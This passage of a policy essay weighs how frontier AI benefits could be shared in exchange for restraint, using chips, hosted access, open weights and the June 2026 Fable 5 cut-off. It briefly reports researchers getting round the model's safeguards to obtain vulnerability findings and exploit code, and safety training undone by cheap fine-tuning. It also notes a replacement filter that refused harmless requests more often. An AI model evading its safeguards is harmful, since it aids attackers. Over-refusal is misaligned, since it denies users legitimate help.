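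The MIRI draft is less open to the charge of inequality because the United States and China would accept the same ceiling on training as everyone else, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. But the two countries would still have more power than other states. They would begin as the only members of the governing council, each with a veto, and could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent.

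A second worry is dependence on foreign AI providers. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025) sets out many ways of sharing AI and the reasons governments might have for doing so. GovAI, which published the report, notes that most nations rely on AI from abroad and have little influence over its development. If hospitals, schools and tax offices came to run on a foreign model, the provider could disrupt all of them at once or change how the model answered.

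Providers may see this dependence as an advantage. Miller found that reliance on imported reactor fuel gave suppliers something to withhold from governments that wanted nuclear weapons. A country that could run everything itself would be safer from pressure but freer to break the agreement. The Emirates reduced the risk of being cut off by buying reactor fuel from six suppliers. A country that received AI from a worldwide monopoly could not do the same, so a promise of continued access would need stronger protection, such as advance notice of a cutoff and a hearing before someone other than the provider.

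Some of the plans also rely on coercion, which may be used against countries that never agreed to them. The MIRI draft authorises members to sabotage or attack AI facilities in any country, including a non-member, if there is credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence. It justifies this as self-defence, on the grounds that such a project would threaten everyone wherever it was. It requires members to try other measures first unless the matter is urgent, and forbids them to annex territory or overthrow governments.

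International lawyers disagree about whether self-defence covers an attack that has not begun, and most reject it for distant threats. The draft's review procedure is also weak against the strongest members. The council reviews every strike made on these grounds but acts only by consensus, so it could not condemn an American strike without American consent. Part of the security that the agreement promises a small country is protection from the other members.

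Recipients have had little part in writing the plans that contain voting rules. None of Forethought's nine founding members is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Scher and colleagues defend a small council because it can react quickly, which may well matter in a field that changes within months. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* calls for broad participation in setting the rules, but acknowledges that consensus is difficult and coordination costly.

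The Montreal Protocol suggests a middle option. Its fund has a small executive committee in which neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other side. The AI drafts could use the same arrangement for decisions about benefits and leave emergencies to a faster body. Recipients would then have some protection against a provider that declared them in breach to save money.

### What governments have offered

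Most official offers to share AI have had purposes other than restraint. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. The summit's declaration took note of a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. In 2025, the General Assembly had decided to hold a regular dialogue on AI governance, with gaps in AI capacity on the agenda and the first meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. None of these initiatives requires a country to stay out of frontier development. The $3 billion is also much smaller than the $100 billion a year that Forethought's formula would share out if the project made $1 trillion a year in profit.

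The American government has treated AI mainly as an export. Its delegation in New Delhi promoted American systems to other countries and rejected global governance of AI. GovAI reports that people now associated with the Trump administration see access to American AI as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. A government with that aim wants its customers to avoid Chinese technology, but may not mind if they build AI industries on American chips. China has courted the same countries. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and promised to share technology with the Global South.

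Competition of this kind weakens any future restraint bargain. A country that can get models, training and chips from one power without giving up frontier development will not value the same package highly when another power attaches that condition. India's exemption from the nuclear export rules similarly weakened the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer, but only after suppliers had reserved much of the nuclear trade for treaty members for years. With AI, the offers without a ban on frontier development have come first.

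## What money, access, chips and model weights would leave with a recipient

The American and Chinese offers of AI leave recipients free to develop frontier systems, but a restraint bargain would have to provide the same kinds of benefit. GovAI sorts these into three forms: the resources that go into AI (computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn.

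A recipient that breaks its promise may keep some of what it has received, and if the provider defaults, the recipient may lose something its hospitals or companies rely on. O'Keefe worries about defectors keeping shared chips and model weights. This implies that every benefit in the scheme should remain useful to a defector without helping it build what it agreed not to build. An AI-designed vaccine easily meets this requirement, since a defector can keep vaccinating people without getting closer to a frontier model.

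GovAI counts downloadable weights as a kind of access, but a provider cannot recall them once someone has copied them. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and users send it requests, so the provider can switch the model off.

| Benefit | What a defecting recipient keeps | What it loses if the provider defaults | Latent capability gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Everything already paid | Future payments | Depends on what the money can buy |
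| Training | The people who stay in the country | Further courses | Grows slowly |
| Rented computing power | Experience, and any models it has copied | The service, at once | Moderate |
| Chips | The chips, until they fail | New chips and technical support | Large, if it has enough of them |
| Chip-making machines | The factory | Parts and maintenance | Large and long-lasting |
| Hosted access | Work already done | The service, at once | Small |
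| Model weights | The model, permanently | Newer versions | Moderate |

### Money

Cash is the most flexible benefit, so recipients may value it more than goods of the same price, but a government could also spend it on the technology it agreed to forgo. Under Forethought's formula, a country of 50 million people would receive about $635 million a year. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, one year's payment would buy about 20,000 chips, ignoring the cost of buildings and electricity. Those chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the draft's limit on training without permission, in about 19 months.

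Cash therefore meets O'Keefe's requirement only if someone also controls the sale of chips. Paying individuals directly, an option GovAI discusses, would leave their government less to spend on a data centre, although the government could tax some of the money back. GovAI also notes that people may object to outsiders deciding who in their country gets money.

The provider's promise is a bigger problem. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would pledge part of any profits above a very high threshold before they know whether they will earn them. If the threshold were 1 per cent of world output, or roughly $1.1 trillion, a company with a profit of $500 billion would owe nothing. A company gives up little by signing such a pledge, but a country that held back in return might wait many years to find out whether the company would pay.

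OpenAI had a similar arrangement. It limited its investors' returns and promised the excess to the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025 it replaced the limits with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent. This removed a commitment designed for enormous profits before OpenAI had made them, although the non-profit may do well from the change and OpenAI had never promised the money to foreign governments. While the change was still a plan, GovAI cited reports that OpenAI wanted to attract investors.

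Governments have a poor record too. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. The United States closed its main aid agency in July 2025. A recipient would be right to set p, the chance of delivery, well below 1 for any payment that depends on an annual budget.

### Chips and the machines that make them

A country that receives chips can use them for medicine, business software or training a frontier model. If it later breaks the agreement, it still has the chips, and it may need them for only a few months to train such a model.

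The MIRI draft restricts sales of chip-making machines more tightly than sales of chips because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, while a factory with the machines can keep producing new chips for many years. The machines are also easier to control, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

The short life of chips protects a provider better against a recipient catching up with the leading developer than against it training a dangerous model. Suppose a recipient owns half as much computing power as the leader, whose capacity doubles every year. If the recipient can buy no more, it will have a sixteenth as much as the leader after three years and will find it very hard to catch up. But 64,000 H100s can still perform 10²⁷ FLOP in six months, however far the leader has advanced, so ageing chips are a weak safeguard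 if a model trained with that much computation is dangerous in itself.

Renting out computing power gives the provider more control. GovAI notes that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud access as needed, and could classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. The recipient country's engineers would still gain experience, particularly if they managed the hardware themselves instead of using ready-made tools. But the country would have no data centre to seize if it left the bargain, and it would lose the computing power if the provider cut it off.

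Training is hard to take back, as India's nuclear engineers showed, but the people trained may leave the country. GovAI cites a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. In that case, much of the latent capability the training created went to other countries, including the likely providers.

In 2025 and 2026, the United States made access to chips depend on several promises, but abstention was not one of them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could have bought advanced chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most of the remaining countries would have had a national limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which a government could double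 by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy.

Even the lower limit would have allowed serious frontier work. A country with 50,000 H100s in one place could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in less than eight months. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A government that had planned its AI strategy around the limits, or had begun negotiating to raise them, had to start again after four months.

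The new administration preferred individual deals. That same month, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirates promised to align their national security rules with American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each company may buy up to 35,000 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. If each chip performs as well as at least two H100s, either company could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in under six months.

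Pax Silica, a declaration the United States launched in December 2025, covers the supply chain from minerals to chips and AI. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India joined in early 2026. Members agree to cooperate on secure supply chains and protect sensitive technology, but they do not give up frontier development.

Security promises are meant to keep China from obtaining American chips, and political alignment makes a recipient a more reliable partner. A government can keep its promises on both and still train the most powerful model it can afford. Indeed, GovAI listed the Emirates in early 2025 among the countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities. In the acceptance inequality, the chip deals lower C, the cost of a recipient's own programme, without requiring the recipient to give up that programme.

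The Gulf deals could still provide a starting point for restraint. Because chips wear out and become outdated, a provider could make each new shipment conditional on a limit on training, much as a reactor supplier can withhold fuel. The provider would have to know where the earlier shipments were. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up. At the 2025 price for H100s, that is roughly 5,000 chips, too few for a large training run but enough to show that export paperwork is not a reliable record of where chips end up.

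### Hosted access and the Fable 5 cut-off

Hosted access comes closest to meeting O'Keefe's requirement. If a recipient defects, the provider can close its account, and the recipient keeps only the work it has already done. Developers can still copy some of a model's capability by training another model on its answers, but the recipient never holds the weights or learns how the provider trained them.

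Access can also be cut off for a recipient that has done nothing wrong. In June 2026 the American government cut off every foreign user of two models at once.

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

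National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department.

The order cited national security but gave no details. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless requests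 more often. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, and the government has not published comparable evidence for its position.

On 26 June the US government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

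The direct damage was probably small. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and they could return to older models. The interruption lasted 18 days, about 5 per cent of a year's access, but on 13 June nobody outside the government could know whether it would last a week or be permanent. A tax office that had spent two years building its systems around one model would have been much worse off. It might not have known how much it depended on the model, because companies' internal tools can send work to a restricted model automatically, as National Law Review warns.

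Anthropic did not want to stop serving its foreign customers, but a contract with the company would have been little help against an order from its government. A bargain built on hosted access therefore needs a promise from the government that controls exports. American allies had no such promise. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reports that Britain and the European Union sought exemptions, and that the administration was not expected to grant Britain's. Britain had signed Pax Silica six months earlier. European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but Washington made no commitment at that stage.

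The cut-off also made other governments more interested in having their own frontier models. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports that Canada's leader pointed to the risk of relying on a few American companies. In the acceptance inequality, p fell because the provider looked less reliable, and V rose because a domestic model would now also protect against a cut-off. Both changes make it harder to persuade a country to hold back.

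Europe may not be able to build its own frontier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes several researchers who want it to try, but also Jonas Geiping, who says Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity generation. He thinks Mistral, the leading French developer, has "fallen far behind". Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not think Europe can compete with models like Fable 5. If he is right, Europe has little of the bargaining power that Stafford and Trager's laggard gets from being able to rejoin the race, and will need another source of it.

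### Weights that anyone can download

A recipient that holds a model's weights can keep using the model whatever the provider does, and loses only the newer versions. Of all forms of AI access, this gives the strongest protection against default, but it requires the provider to give up control. GovAI notes that once a model has spread widely, restricting or recalling it becomes practically impossible, even if safety problems emerge.

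Built-in safeguards do little to change this. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's service for customising a hosted model, so closed models have this weakness too. But a company can close a customer's account if it notices the tampering, whereas nobody can stop someone running a copied model at home.

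A recipient given a model's weights can run and adapt the model, but doesn't learn from them how to train the next one. Gomes stresses that cheap use of someone else's model does not give a country the hardware for large training runs, which remains concentrated. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the graphics chips used for AI, and China and the United States have nearly as many of these centres as all the others combined. A recipient's engineers would learn something from adapting a model, and they could use the model to write training material for another, but they could make little progress without chips. Giving a recipient both weights and chips is therefore much riskier than giving either alone.

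Many developers already give weights away, so it is unclear what a provider would be offering. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate predates the models released in 2026, and averages across many tests can hide larger gaps in particular skills. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report are more recent but much narrower. In them, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models known for open weights, reproduced the findings that had led to the ban on Fable 5. This did not make it equal to the restricted models, since Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

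Free models lower the value of both the provider's offer and the recipient's own programme. Suppose a country values its own frontier model at 10, reliable access to a foreign one at 8, and a free model at 6. Foreign access adds only 2 over the free model, so it is a poor reward. But the country's own programme adds only 4, so if it costs 4 or more, the country has no reason to start one and would hold back even without an offer of access.

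Some governments may want the skills in which free models are weakest. If a government's own frontier model would give it a large advantage in cyber operations, a free model that writes good letters and ordinary software is no substitute. The provider could match that advantage only by sharing the capability it most wants to keep to itself. Hosted access and free weights are therefore best suited to countries that want them for peaceful uses, much as reactors on imported fuel suited the Emirates.

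Free models still cost money to use because they need hardware and electricity. About a third of the world's people also have no reliable internet connection. In early 2025, GovAI calculated that moderate use of one leading hosted model cost about $18 a month, equal to 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. But prices have fallen quickly. Gomes cites a 280-fold drop between November 2022 and October 2024 in the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

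A provider could offer what downloaded model weights do not include, such as networks, affordable devices and help with adapting models to local languages. GovAI regards basic digital infrastructure as a promising, low-risk place to start. A fibre-optic cable does little to advance a frontier AI programme, and the recipient keeps it if the provider loses interest. But a country would get much of this benefit from ordinary development aid, so the provider would have to explain why this help now came with a condition.

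The supply of free weights could also end. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen, also quoted by The Decoder, warns against counting on commercial companies to keep releasing them. The models already released would remain available, but they would lose value as newer models surpassed them. V would then rise again for a country that had given up its own programme because free models were good enough.

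### Devices that bind the provider

A provider can make its promise more believable by arranging to lose something if it defaults, or by making default physically difficult. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines both approaches in a more alarming case, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It calls the first approach costly signalling and the second a foreclosure guarantee.

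They identify two difficulties that also apply to benefit sharing. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to deter default today may be trivial once AI has made the provider far richer and stronger. If a provider posted a $100 billion bond and later stood to gain $1 trillion a year by defaulting, it would recover the amount of the bond in about five weeks. The "type shift" problem is that the government that made the promise may be replaced by one with different aims, or may change its mind as its power grows. The chip rule that lasted four months is a mild example of this second problem.

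Public promises are the simplest costly signal, but a weak one. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments can retaliate only if the provider still needs something from them. Allies immediately protested the Fable 5 order, but Anthropic attributes the order's end to work on the safeguards and talks with Washington, so there is little sign that the protests were decisive.

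Reassurance does not have to be complete. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could give the United States overwhelming power, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get that power first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it against the rival. The combined risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12 per cent. A commitment that halved the last figure would reduce the risk to 6 per cent, which might be enough to prevent a desperate response. Patell and Guest make this point without numbers, and add that the commitment may need to hold only until the rival catches up.

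Emirati and Qatari state investors have already bought shares in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, and GovAI describes a proposal for a public fund that would hold shares across the AI industry and distribute the dividends internationally. Shares rise in value as the companies succeed, which partly addresses the power shift problem. They also leave the recipient with little latent capability. But they do not guarantee access to a model, and the June order made no exception for investors. The provider's government could also freeze the shares, as Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

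Some recipients also have data centres on their soil, and more are under construction. Röttger suggests that Europe should tie contracts for access to investment in data centres and back them with credible threats over trade. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, similarly proposes that European countries make themselves the best place for American companies to build, in return for robust agreements on access to frontier models. She wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing power to rise from 5 to 20 per cent within five years.

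If the provider defaults, the host can keep the data centre, but that alone does not keep a model running. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a European using a server in Frankfurt would still have lost access. As a fallback, the host could seize the chips and run open models on them. But the chips would be just as useful for a training run that the restraint agreement forbids, and the provider would have to weigh that before agreeing to build.

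Splitting a frontier model's weights, as in Forethought's draft, is still only a proposal, although cryptographers have long known how to divide a key among several holders. If all nine founders had to agree to unlock the model, any one of them could cut off the service, but if any five were enough, five would have to refuse. Splitting the key does not protect a copy that is already running, because the computers need usable weights, and whoever controls the building might extract them. It also does not stop a powerful founder from training a replacement.

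Hardware limits are mostly proposals too. Chips could be designed to report their location or block certain kinds of training. GovAI thinks such controls still need substantial research, and older chips would not have them. The controls would restrict the recipient more than the provider, which might make a cautious government willing to share more chips. But if the provider alone could change the limits remotely, it could switch off a data centre that the recipient owns. Shared control would reduce that risk but make it harder to respond quickly to cheating.

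Patell and Guest think some measures would not need a major technical breakthrough, including hardware mechanisms against certain AI capabilities and rules requiring a model to respect other countries' sovereignty. They consider escrow, defensive "active shields" and systems that degrade automatically more speculative.

Some governments have a simpler safeguard, because they can withhold something the provider needs. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require, and Japan produces much of the other equipment for making chips. Dada argues that technology may make any one of these advantages redundant, so the countries should bargain together for access. Such a coalition could make default damaging to the provider without giving its members any new capability. Most countries that might accept a restraint bargain control nothing comparable and would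 depend on the coalition to include them.
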